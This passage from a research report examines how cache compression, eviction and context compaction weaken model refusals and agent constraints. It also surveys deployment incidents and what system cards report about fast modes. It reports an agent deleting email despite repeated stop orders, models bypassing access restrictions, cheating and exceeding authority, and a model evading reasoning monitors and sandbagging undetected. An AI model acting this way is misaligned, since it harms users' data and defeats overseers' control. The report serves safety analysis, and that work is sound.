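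An operator who watches only the speed and acceptance rate of speculative decoding would miss this damage. With a 4-bit cache, the refusal rate of a Qwen target model fell from 63.2% to zero, but the server still accepted 23.5% of the draft tokens and generated 17 tokens a second, both plausible values.

### How rounding can erase a refusal

Each position in a key's list of numbers is called a channel. A few channels, called outliers, vary far more than the others. If all channels share one scale, the outliers determine the size of the rounding steps.

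Suppose an outlier channel spans a range of 60 and another channel spans a range of 2. Four bits provide 16 values, or 15 steps, so if the channels share a scale, each step is 60/15 = 4. The smaller channel then rounds to one or two values and loses most of its information. With its own scale, it would have steps of about 0.13. If the smaller channel helps the model recognize a harmful request, a shared scale can remove the refusal while the outliers preserve most of what the model needs to write fluent text.

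Xu and colleagues test for this by compressing the most sensitive layer in two ways, once with a shared scale and once with a separate scale for each channel. They then calculate

reduction = 1 − flip rate with separate scales / flip rate with a shared scale.

A high value suggests that the information needed for refusals lies outside the outliers, as in Gemma-2-9B, where separate scales removed all the flips. In Qwen-2.5-7B, they removed only 54.5% of the flips, probably because some of this information lies in the outliers. Compressing the keys does much more damage than compressing the values. In eight of nine models, compressing only the keys caused at least 76% of the damage, presumably because errors in the keys change which earlier tokens the model attends to.

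The number of sensitive layers also varies between models. Compressing only the first layer of Qwen to 3 bits flipped 68.8% of its refusals. In Yi-1.5-9B, compressing any one of 33 of the 48 layers flipped more than 10% of refusals, so protecting one or two layers would achieve little.

The account fits the experiments reasonably well, but one of its most striking numbers is partly inferred. Xu and colleagues state that the features behind refusals are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to rounding than the model's internal activity as a whole. They derive this range by assuming that those features carry very little of the signal's total energy. More direct evidence comes from comparing the rounding error with a known "refusal direction" in two models' activations. The error pointed 8.2 times more strongly along that direction in the model that separate scales helped less.

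### Repairing the compressed cache

The diagnosis suggests two repairs, and neither requires retraining. One gives every group of 64 channels its own scale, which increases the cache's memory use by about 3%. The other keeps the most sensitive layers in 16 bits. The table shows results on AdvBench.

| Model | Cache precision | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Repair | Extra cache memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
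| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% | first two layers in 16 bits | 7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 bits | 91.8% | 2.7% | grouped scales | about 3% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2 bits | 46.2% | 2.5% | grouped scales | about 3% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 bits | 51.6% | 7.6% | grouped scales | about 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 bits | 43.8% | 6.9% | first 15 layers in 16 bits | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 bits | 15.2% | 7.3% | grouped scales | about 3% |

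The wrong repair can be almost useless. Grouped scales left Qwen with a flip rate of 88.2%, and protecting Gemma's first two layers left it with a flip rate of 79.2%. Protecting more layers is not always better, since Qwen did worse with its first four layers in 16 bits than with its first two. Finding the right repair takes about 35 minutes on one GPU.

The diagnosis does not guarantee that a repair will work. In a test with a different set of prompts, grouped scales did not help Mistral-7B and raised Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate by 45.8%. Where the repair did work, Mistral-7B still lost 7.3% of its refusals. An operator should therefore use the diagnosis to choose a repair and then run a full safety test on the repaired model.

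### Discarding cached tokens

Another way to shrink the cache is eviction, which drops tokens that seem unimportant. Eviction methods usually judge importance by how much attention a token receives, so they may drop a short safety rule or a few harmful words. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) found that eviction weakens some instructions in a prompt faster than others, depending on the method and the model. A model may therefore lose one rule in its system prompt, such as an instruction to keep the prompt secret, while still following most of the others.

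In *AnchorKV*, Ni and Lao (2026) tested jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B with FastKV, which in this test passed only 25% of the tokens on to the later layers. When another model wrote the attacks, FastKV raised their average success rate over ten runs from 29.9% to 63.2%. When Llama wrote the attacks itself, the rate rose from 44.0% to 50.6%.

One explanation the researchers offer is that the text disguising a jailbreak attracts so much attention that cache compression discards words from the harmful request, leaving the model too little evidence of danger. Their fix, AnchorKV, takes the average difference between the keys of harmful and harmless prompts and scores each token by how far its key points in the harmful direction. It then lowers the priority of high-scoring tokens, making them more likely to be discarded. It exempts some tokens, including the 30% that seem most important to the prompt.

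At the best setting, AnchorKV reduced attack success from 68% to 13% in a single run. The average score on a set of long-document tasks fell from 47.6 to 46.6, compared with 49.2 for the full cache. A much stronger penalty raised attack success to 78%.

This success is hard to reconcile with the proposed explanation. If losing harmful words makes the model comply, discarding more of them should make it less safe. A model that has lost part of a request to eviction may fail to detect that the request is harmful, but it may also lack the information needed to answer. An earlier defence called RobustKV relies on the second effect and discards the tokens that receive the least attention.

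Ni and Lao's scoring makes the mechanism harder to identify. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no standard refusal phrase, such as "I apologize", so a confused or harmless answer could count as a success. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined this problem on Qwen2.5-3B in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*. They put 2,048 tokens of filler before each of 200 harmful requests and kept only the first four tokens and the last 30% of the cache.

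| Measure | Full cache | After eviction |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals according to keywords | 98.0% | 80.5% |
| Refusals according to the HarmBench classifier | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Mathematics and logic questions answered correctly | 50.0% | 50.0% |

A human reader checked 56 answers on which the two methods disagreed and agreed with the classifier on 53. Most of the answers were refusals phrased in unusual words. In a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 3B, the refusal rate measured by keywords fell from 96% to 39%, although the classifier counted every answer as a refusal both times. Part of the increase that Ni and Lao measured may therefore be a measurement artefact, though they used a different eviction method and actual jailbreaks.

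The gap between the two measures depended on length. Without filler, the keyword rate did not change, and with 512 tokens of filler it fell by only 3 points, which could easily be due to chance. The gap remained when the system prompt was removed, so the loss of safety instructions cannot be the whole explanation. SnapKV, which uses attention to choose which tokens to keep, caused no drop.

Eviction may still weaken real refusals somewhat. On another set of 200 HarmBench prompts, the refusal rate measured by the classifier fell from 97.0% to 92.5%. The evidence of harm from eviction is weaker than the evidence from cache quantization, where Xu and colleagues used a trained classifier and checked it against human ratings.

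### What this implies for commercial fast modes

These experiments all used open models, most with fewer than 10 billion parameters and the largest with 72 billion. Size seems to help in some cases, since Mistral-Small-24B withstood a 4-bit cache better than Mistral-7B did. But it doesn't reliably protect a model. Qwen-2.5-72B lost 98.4% of its refusals with a 2-bit cache, and lossy speculative decoding also weakened a 70-billion-parameter Llama. How far the results apply to much larger commercial models is unknown.

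Companies have also disclosed little about how they produce their fast modes. Google reports using speculative decoding in products such as AI Overviews in Search, but this alone does not reveal the acceptance rule. The two guesses about Anthropic's fast mode are smaller batches and strict speculative decoding, and either would probably carry much less risk than a compressed cache. These experiments do not show that any commercial fast mode is less safe than the standard one.

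The results apply more directly to companies that host open models themselves. These companies can change the cache format in vLLM with a single setting, and the software may not report everything that changes as a result. For instance, Zhang found that if a network check fails, vLLM silently switches to a slower program for reading the cache, so two servers with the same settings may run different computations.

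## What has gone wrong in deployed systems

Companies rarely describe how they serve their models until something breaks. Most public evidence about deployed configurations therefore comes from postmortems, users' reports and outside checks of hosted models. Few of these sources measured safety, but several describe the same kinds of changes that weakened refusals in experiments.

### Short requests on long-context servers

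In August 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults. The first began on 5 August, when the routing system started sending some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for the upcoming million-token window. At first, the system misrouted 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

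About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong servers. This is compatible with a low rate per request. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of misrouting, a user who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouted request. In fact, follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so requests were not independent and some users were affected much more than others. Misrouting also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

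Anthropic found and fixed the routing error but did not explain in its account why servers set up for long inputs gave worse answers to short ones. The long window itself may not have been the cause.

The other two faults involved attempts to make the software faster. One made rare tokens too probable, so that a few English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters. The other was a compiler bug that affected a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable next tokens. The bug sometimes made the method drop the most probable token, but only at certain batch sizes and in certain model configurations, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic switched to the exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency. If the missing token would have begun a refusal, such a bug could in principle make a model comply, but the postmortem reports only lower quality.

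Anthropic's usual checks, which include safety evaluations and a trial on a small group of users, did not catch the faults. Anthropic says this was because its evaluations were noisy, Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy controls limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. The low initial rate of misrouted requests probably also made the faults harder to detect. At 0.8%, a test of 200 requests would reach the wrong servers fewer than two times on average. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on its production systems.

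### Less reasoning and older hardware in coding tools

A second round of complaints, in spring 2026, concerned Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again identifies three causes, two of which reduced the reasoning available to the model.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In its own tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Users found the program less intelligent, yet most stayed on the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. The company reversed the change on 7 April.

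The second cause was a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once, to save time. From 26 March to 10 April, it instead cleared the reasoning on every later turn and kept only the latest block. The model's context still held its earlier edits but not its reasons for making them, and users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, so a test that always started a new session would have missed it.

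The third cause was an instruction to write less, including a limit of 25 words between tool calls. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days.

Anthropic treats all three as quality problems and reports no refusal rates. The line between quality and safety is less clear for a tool that writes software, since insecure code can do harm even if nobody asked for anything harmful. Fortune (2026) reported that cybersecurity professionals had warned of potentially dangerous code quality, but their warning does not show how many vulnerabilities there were. The change of default also deserves its own safety test, because GPT-oss-120b was much less safe at lower effort on long documents.

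OpenAI had investigated similar complaints about its coding tool, Codex, the previous autumn. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse in tests, and an analysis of user retention gave this finding some support, so the team removed the hardware. A bug in the sampling software affected less than 0.25% of sessions, making the model switch languages mid-sentence. These problems affected quality, but the model also sometimes deleted and recreated a file when an edit failed, which could lose the user's work if something interrupted it between the two steps.

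### Safeguards in long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards.

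OpenAI did not give a failure rate or say at what length the problem begins, and its explanation is tentative. As in the experiments on goal drift, a conversation's content may matter more than its length.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI has since put the reliability of an updated GPT-5 at over 95% in longer, more challenging conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes further training to recognize warning signs that emerge gradually. It also introduces "safety summaries", short notes that carry serious warning signs into later conversations for a limited time.

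In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, the updates improved safe responses by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. It cannot be a 50% increase on the earlier 95%, so the two announcements must use different tests or measures. Both sets of tests concentrate on difficult cases, so they don't measure how often safeguards fail in ordinary long conversations.

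### An agent that deleted email without permission

In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, connected an AI agent called OpenClaw to an email inbox. According to Yue's posts, reproduced in Willison (2026), Yue asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway. Screenshots show that it continued despite several messages from Yue, including "Stop don't do anything", until Yue ran to the computer to stop it.

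The harm was a safety matter in that an agent deleted emails against explicit instructions. It is less clear how much it deleted. A speaker quoted by Fortune (2026) in March said Yue had lost the entire inbox, but the commands in the screenshots target older emails that were not on a list to keep.

Yue blamed compaction. The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was so large that the software had to summarize the session, and Yue believes the summary left the instruction out. This is plausible but unproven. Another user suggested that instructions to be proactive might have caused the deletions. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's reply that she had removed all such instructions she could find but might have missed something. A lost instruction also does not explain why the agent ignored the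 later messages telling it to stop.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether this explanation was plausible. They gave an agent based on GPT-oss-120b a similar inbox and instruction, compacted the session at 100,000 tokens, then sent a message such as "continue" that did not authorize any deletions. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but after compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them.

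The summaries kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). Comparing these two groups is more informative than comparing behavior before and after compaction, because the agent received the message to continue only after compaction. Repeating the instruction in that message reduced sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so the lost instruction was probably the main cause but not the only one. The experiment makes Yue's account more credible, but it cannot establish what happened in Yue's session.

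### How often compaction drops a rule

Real coding sessions give a better idea of how common such losses are. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 Claude Code sessions that had undergone compaction. One language model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before compaction, and a second checked whether the next summary kept them. The second model judged that 19% were missing, while a judge from another model family put the figure at 24.5%.

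| Type of constraint | Missing from the summary |
|---|---|
| Features the software should have | 6.2% |
| How the agent should work | 35.9% |
| What the agent should not do or touch | 36.8% |

The constraints most relevant to safety were therefore among those most often lost. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without knowing what it must not touch. An agent can also rediscover a missing feature by reading its own files, but a prohibition may exist nowhere except in the conversation. (Even when a prohibition stays in the context, models may follow it less as a session grows.)

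Wang and colleagues found much heavier losses, with summaries keeping only 17% of constraints on average. Their setup was harsher because they mostly tested small or open models and placed a constraint once, at the start of about 100,000 tokens of other material. In two of three scenarios, they joined unrelated sessions to reach that length. With 10,000 tokens from one agent, summaries kept about 90% of constraints. When a separate program extracted the constraints and added them back after summarization, more than 90% were kept in all three scenarios.

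Repeated compaction makes the losses worse. Salle and colleagues also gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.9 rules and the tenth omitted 1.9, even though the summary prompt included an instruction to preserve constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7. But the agents that cheated had started cheating before the first compaction, so the missing rules cannot explain why they began.

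Tibo likewise reports that Codex performed worse as the number of compactions in a session rose. The team changed the software to avoid summarizing summaries and added a warning advising users to keep conversations short.

On long tasks, agents can also fail to follow an instruction that is still available to them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. The model was told to post its results only on Slack, but it got around access restrictions and published them on GitHub, as the benchmark's instructions asked. OpenAI closed the post, but other participants had already used the method.

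OpenAI's existing tests had not captured such behaviour, so the company paused access and built new tests and monitoring from the observed failures. It attributes the incidents mainly to the model's persistence, since earlier models stopped when they met a restriction. It also found that its models retained instructions less well in long runs, and that training them to retain instructions kept the new model aligned for longer. OpenAI did not establish how much this forgetting contributed to each safety failure.

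### The same open weights from different providers

Anyone with enough hardware can serve an open model, so many companies can sell access to the same named model. In November 2025, Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, sent 4,000 requests to each of several providers and compared their tool calls with those of its own service. These are some of the results listed in its *K2 Vendor Verifier*. A call is valid if it follows the required format.

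| Provider | K2 Thinking: tool calls | K2 Thinking: valid | K2 0905: valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,958 | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,703 | 100% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 2,071 | 86.9% | 100% |
| Together | 1,893 | 84.6% | 72.0% |
| Chutes | 3,657 | 83.1% | 96.7% |

A provider's result for one model did not reliably predict its result for another. Chutes' version of K2 Thinking called a tool in 91% of requests, compared with 49% for Moonshot's own version. An agent that calls tools almost twice as often has more chances to do something unwanted, though the test did not check whether any of the calls were harmful.

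Moonshot also scored how closely each provider agreed with its own service about when to call a tool. Some variation is normal. Repeated runs of Moonshot's K2 Thinking service scored only about 76%, so it accepts any score above 73%. Chutes scored 68%. Moonshot competes with these providers to sell access to Kimi, but it has published its testing program and half of the test requests, so others can check the results.

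The causes are often mundane. Moonshot's later account, *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, attributes many early complaints to wrong sampling settings. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends versions of Moonshot's Kimi models with updated chat templates, the rules for turning a conversation into the text a model reads. Moonshot's newer checks include a mathematics test with very long answers, because short tests can miss faults in the KV cache and damage from quantization.

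Outside auditors of other models have trouble identifying causes. *DiFR* (2025) compares five public Llama 3.1 8B services with a reference and notes that a difference may come from heavy quantization or just from a different chat template. In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) audited seven routes to hosted DeepSeek models. A route's deviation from the reference was a poor predictor of its score on difficult science questions. But on routes with extreme deviations, success on long terminal tasks declined as exposure to the model increased. A service could therefore pass a short question-and-answer test and still do badly as an agent.

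Providers also differ in how much text they accept and how they report errors. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that some providers returned an empty answer with a success code when a request had failed. A careless safety tester could count these empty answers as refusals. Several of the researchers work for the company whose service supplied the data, and they did not measure answer quality. None of these comparisons measured refusals, so they show differences in service and tool use but not in safety.

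### Why these cases give no failure rate

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records Yue's case, but not how many other OpenClaw users gave a similar instruction and had their sessions compacted. Without that number, we can't calculate how often such sessions go wrong.

Reports are also a biased sample. People complain when their code stops working, but someone who asks for a harmful answer and gets one has no reason to complain. Weakened refusals could therefore go unnoticed for longer than a drop in quality, and the small number of reported safety failures is only weak evidence that serving faults rarely cause them. Yue's position also made the case unusually newsworthy. Companies choose what to publish, so one that explains its faults in detail can look less reliable than one that says nothing.

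Even exact percentages may not measure harm. Anthropic's 16% is the share of requests that reached the wrong servers in one hour, not the share of bad answers. The 36.8% for prohibitions lost in Claude Code applies only to sessions with compaction, and Salle and colleagues did not measure whether the agents then broke them.

Multiplying that figure by the 37% of sessions in which Wang and colleagues' agent deleted emails after losing its instruction would not reliably estimate how often compaction leads to a violation. The result would be about 14%, but the first number comes from programmers using Claude Code and the second from GPT-oss-120b in a task designed to encourage email deletion. In real use, many lost prohibitions never become relevant again, and users may stop some violations before they do any damage.

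## What developers report having tested, and what the rules require

Customers usually can't find out how a company serves its models, but they can read what it says it tested, mainly in the system card or model card. A developer publishes this document with a new model to describe its safety tests and safeguards. Cards seldom cover every configuration the developer sells. When a result is missing, the developer either didn't run the test or didn't publish the outcome.

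Some developers say whether they skipped a test or ran it without publishing the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company did not run its most demanding biology tests on GPT-6 Luna, its fastest model, because Luna had scored below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the easier ones. OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark for dangerous capabilities but gave no scores in its announcement. If a system card doesn't mention a configuration, readers can conclude only that the developer did not report a result for it.

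### Cards that score modes separately

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) has the clearest comparison, because it scores one model with and without reasoning. Lower is better in every row.

| Test | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 0% | 0% |
| The same, with a jailbreak in the user's message | 0% | 0% |
| The same, with a jailbreak in the system prompt | 0% | 1% |
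| Harmful agent tasks answered (AgentHarm) | 8% | 10% |
| Prompt injections that succeeded (AgentDojo) | 0% | 3% |
| Dishonest answers under pressure (MASK) | 47% | 63% |
| Sycophancy | 10% | 13% |
| Political bias, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Wherever the modes differ, the one without reasoning does worse. Most of the gaps are small, and the card gives no error ranges. But the honesty test has 1,000 questions, so chance is unlikely to explain its 16-point gap. xAI also tried adding an instruction to be truthful. This lowered the dishonesty rate by 26 points with reasoning but only 9 without it, so a developer who tested the instruction only with reasoning on would overestimate how much it helps in the faster mode.

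xAI tested Grok 4 Fast's knowledge of weapons and hacking only with reasoning on. This makes sense for a capability test, which asks how much harm a model could help with at its best. For refusals, though, the worst case may be the setting with the least reasoning.

The modes in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) are a single agent and a team of agents.

| Test | Single agent | Multi-agent |
|---|---|---|
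| Harmful requests answered | 0% | 0% |
| The same, with a jailbreak in the user's message | 1% | 2% |
| The same, with a jailbreak in the system prompt | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful agent tasks answered | 30% | not reported |
| Prompt injections that succeeded | 33% | not reported |
| Dishonest answers under pressure | 27% | not reported |
| Answers changed by misleading information | 4% | 3% |
| Sycophancy in paired conversations | 35% | 38% |
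| Calibration error (overconfidence) | 0.19 | 0.26 |

xAI explains that the honesty test overrides the system prompt, which interferes with the instructions for each agent in the team. It gives no reason for leaving out the other two results. These gaps matter most, because the single agent failed these tests about a third of the time and they come closest to the work that people would give a team of agents.

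OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports separate tests of the two versions of GPT-5.1. Instant resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessor, while Thinking resisted them about as well as its predecessor did. Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on harassment, hateful language and sexual content, but better on mental health. Instant did slightly worse on mental health than the previous month's version of GPT-5 Instant. Each comparison is with an older model of the same type, so the results don't establish whether Instant or Thinking is safer. Instant can also reason before answering some prompts, so the names don't indicate exactly how much reasoning each version does. OpenAI's next system card, for GPT-5.2, includes both types in one table.

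Developers also assess modes that use more computation than usual. In 2025, Google published a separate model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. OpenAI offers a similar setting called Pro. For GPT-5.5, it tested Pro separately only where the extra computation could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. This approach is good for finding added capability, but it would miss weakened refusals in a setting that uses less computation.

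### Reasoning effort and model size

OpenAI now reports many results by reasoning effort. Its preview card for GPT-5.6 replaced single performance scores with curves across effort levels, and the GPT-6 Astra card specifies the effort level for many alignment results. At maximum effort, for example, Astra tried to get around a warning or access restriction in 19% of attempts, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

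Higher effort can also make a result harder to interpret. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples at the xhigh setting and 50.6% at max. The increase may be partly because longer reasoning leaves more room for such remarks. Either way, good behaviour at the highest setting is weaker evidence of how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

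The evidence for Anthropic's models is more limited. According to a company post quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Claude Fable 5 always reasons and the effort setting controls only how much, so there is no non-reasoning mode to compare. Anthropic names the effort level for at least some capability results, but even a stated configuration can be wrong. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for this model, Anthropic corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 had done best on a business simulation from "max" to "high". OpenAI also had to revise Astra's health scores because of a misconfigured test.

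Developers usually report separate scores for smaller models. The table shows how often the GPT-6 models refused when OpenAI tested them against known jailbreaks without the classifiers that protect them in production.

| Type of request | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
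| Violence, severe | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

Luna failed on 27% of severe biology requests and Astra on 1.8%. A customer who switches to Luna for speed gets a much less robust model, and could not have learned this from Astra's scores. OpenAI adds that some of Luna's better scores may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests.

### Long sessions instead of long inputs

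Neither xAI model card gives results by input length. This is a serious gap for Grok 4 Fast because it accepts two million tokens and refused far fewer harmful agent tasks when Hadeliya and colleagues added 200,000 tokens of padding.

OpenAI tests its models on long material, but often without varying the length. Its difficult tests for GPT-5.1 were typically very long conversations in which earlier models had given bad answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) introduced simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm that develop in response to the model's replies. The published score is the share of the model's messages that follow the rules, which can make long conversations look safer than they are. If 99% of messages are safe and failures are independent, a conversation with 50 replies has a 39% chance of containing at least one unsafe reply.

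The Astra card compares shorter and longer sessions for dots, OpenAI's always-on agents. Each test consisted of an initial task, five or ten related tasks and a final task, and what the agent was allowed to do often changed without an explicit announcement. The agents moderately exceeded their authority in 8.6% of the shorter sessions and 19.7% of the longer ones, though OpenAI saw no severe violations. Longer sessions offer more opportunities to fail, but if the risk per task had stayed constant, the rate would have risen only to about 14%, so the agents may have become somewhat less careful as the work accumulated. Explicit reasoning budgets made little difference in the shorter sessions but improved results in the longer ones.

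Giving the agents more time had much less effect. Astra persisted against a warning in 17.2% of runs with a simulated budget of four minutes and 15.0% with a budget of a year. In another test, the agents received 500 emails per run, a third of them attacks, and none of the attacks succeeded in 100 runs. This is encouraging for agents that read a lot of untrusted text, but the test didn't measure how the failure rate changes with length.

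### Which version the testers had

| Card | Version tested |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | near-final checkpoint |
| Grok 4.20 | released checkpoint unless stated otherwise; outside testers had an early one |
| GPT-5.1 | near-final checkpoints for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | the version released on 26 February 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | near-final version for Apollo Research; pre-release versions for the biology evaluator SecureBio |

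A near-final checkpoint is probably a good guide to what the released model can do, since abilities rarely change much in the last days of training. Refusals may be less stable, because developers can still adjust them late. An early version can also be more capable than the released model. METR, an independent evaluator, tested an early version of the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released one, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. METR's capability estimate therefore errs toward overstating the released model's abilities, but it doesn't show how that model handles harmful requests.

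Anthropic often reports one set of results for two products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) presents Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model, with stricter safeguards on Fable. For the previous pair, Anthropic measured misaligned behaviour such as deception on Mythos 5 and expected similar behaviour from Fable 5 because the underlying model was the same. This is reasonable for the model itself but leaves out the effect of the safeguards. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead if the topic is cybersecurity, and Opus 5 does if it is biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). An older model may therefore answer a customer's riskiest requests.

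### Is one test enough for two speeds?

The two xAI cards and the cards for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 Instant do not give separate results for a faster serving tier, and neither do the jailbreak, alignment and monitoring sections of the Astra card. OpenAI publishes new safety documents mainly when the model changes. The recent entries on its *Deployment safety* page include addenda for GPT-6.1 Terra and an October update to GPT-6 Luna, but none for Fast mode or Ultrafast.

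The case for testing only one speed is that the weights are the same and Anthropic promises unchanged capabilities. If the serving method is also lossless, repeating every safety test would mostly measure noise, and the money would be better spent on testing long inputs or low effort settings.

However, outsiders can't check this because they don't know the method, and a promise about capabilities doesn't cover refusals. Anthropic's engineers know what they changed and may have good reasons for skipping a second test. It would help customers a great deal if the company said whether the method is lossless. The company would also need to date that statement, because it warns in its Claude Code documentation that the configuration behind fast mode may change for two of its older models.

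According to the same documentation, users can switch fast mode on or off while Claude is working, and the change takes effect from the next turn. If they reach the fast mode rate limit, Claude Code falls back to standard speed and later returns to fast mode automatically. Turning on fast mode also switches the model to Opus if the current model doesn't support fast mode. A transcript labelled "fast" may therefore contain answers at two speeds or from two models, so testing one speed may not describe a whole session.

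Claude Code now also offers fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2, although the API's fast mode page lists only Opus models. Anthropic suggests combining fast mode with lower effort on straightforward tasks, and charges the same fast mode price across the full million-token window. Customers can therefore easily combine high speed, low effort and a very long input. GPT-oss-120b was far less safe with low effort and long inputs together than with either alone.

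### Two faster models, two kinds of assurance

OpenAI's statement about Codex-Spark is mainly about capability. After its standard pre-release process, which included baseline cybersecurity tests, OpenAI concluded that Spark had no plausible chance of reaching its "High" threshold in cybersecurity or biology. OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for models at that level. It had treated the full GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, so Spark's lower rating exempts it from safeguards that the full model required. A weaker model can do less damage, but customers can't learn from the statement how often Spark complies with harmful requests that are within its abilities.

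Microsoft reports in *grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning* that this fast xAI model, which it sells on its Azure cloud service, was less safe than other models it had evaluated and offered in the same programme. The model was more likely to produce hateful, sexual or violent content or to glorify self-harm, and jailbreaks succeeded significantly more often. Microsoft requires customers to add a safety message and its content filter, but warns that these will probably not remove all the risks.

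Microsoft compared Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning to other models on Azure, not to the same model with reasoning, so the results don't establish that skipping the reasoning caused the problem. They still show the value of a second evaluator, since xAI had reported almost no successful jailbreaks in either mode in its model card for the earlier Grok 4 Fast. However, Microsoft tested a newer model, probably with different prompts.

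### Monitoring a model that writes down less of its reasoning

Companies also use a model's written reasoning to detect misbehaviour. A second model, the monitor, reads the reasoning, the actions or both and flags anything suspicious. When the model writes less reasoning, the monitor has less evidence, even if the model behaves the same way.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor from its reasoning alone than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning that often leaves out or weakens the evidence. Astra also produces empty or nearly empty reasoning more often than Sol. The difference is especially clear at medium effort, where Astra writes much less. When OpenAI compared longer reasoning of equal length, the gap largely closed in three test environments but remained in two others. In one of these, a planted hint changed Astra's answers to health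 questions, but Astra presented them in its reasoning as independent judgements.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra has a 50% chance of solving a mathematics problem that would take a person 30.9 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 3.6 minutes. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI does not plan to offer a setting without reasoning.

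A company can't assume that a higher effort setting will produce a readable record of a model's reasoning. When OpenAI instructed Astra to escape a sandbox secretly, it evaded the reasoning monitor more easily at lower effort, because longer reasoning gave it more chances to mention the plan. But in another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack an unauthorized target and mentioned that a monitor would read its reasoning. Some successful attacks at the highest effort levels then contained no reasoning.

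Monitors that also saw Astra's actions did much better, catching every escape in the first test and every successful attack in the second. But they were poor at detecting deliberate underperformance, which can look like an honest mistake. When OpenAI asked Astra to do badly on coding tasks and avoid detection, the first layer of its production monitor caught only 2.1% of cases.

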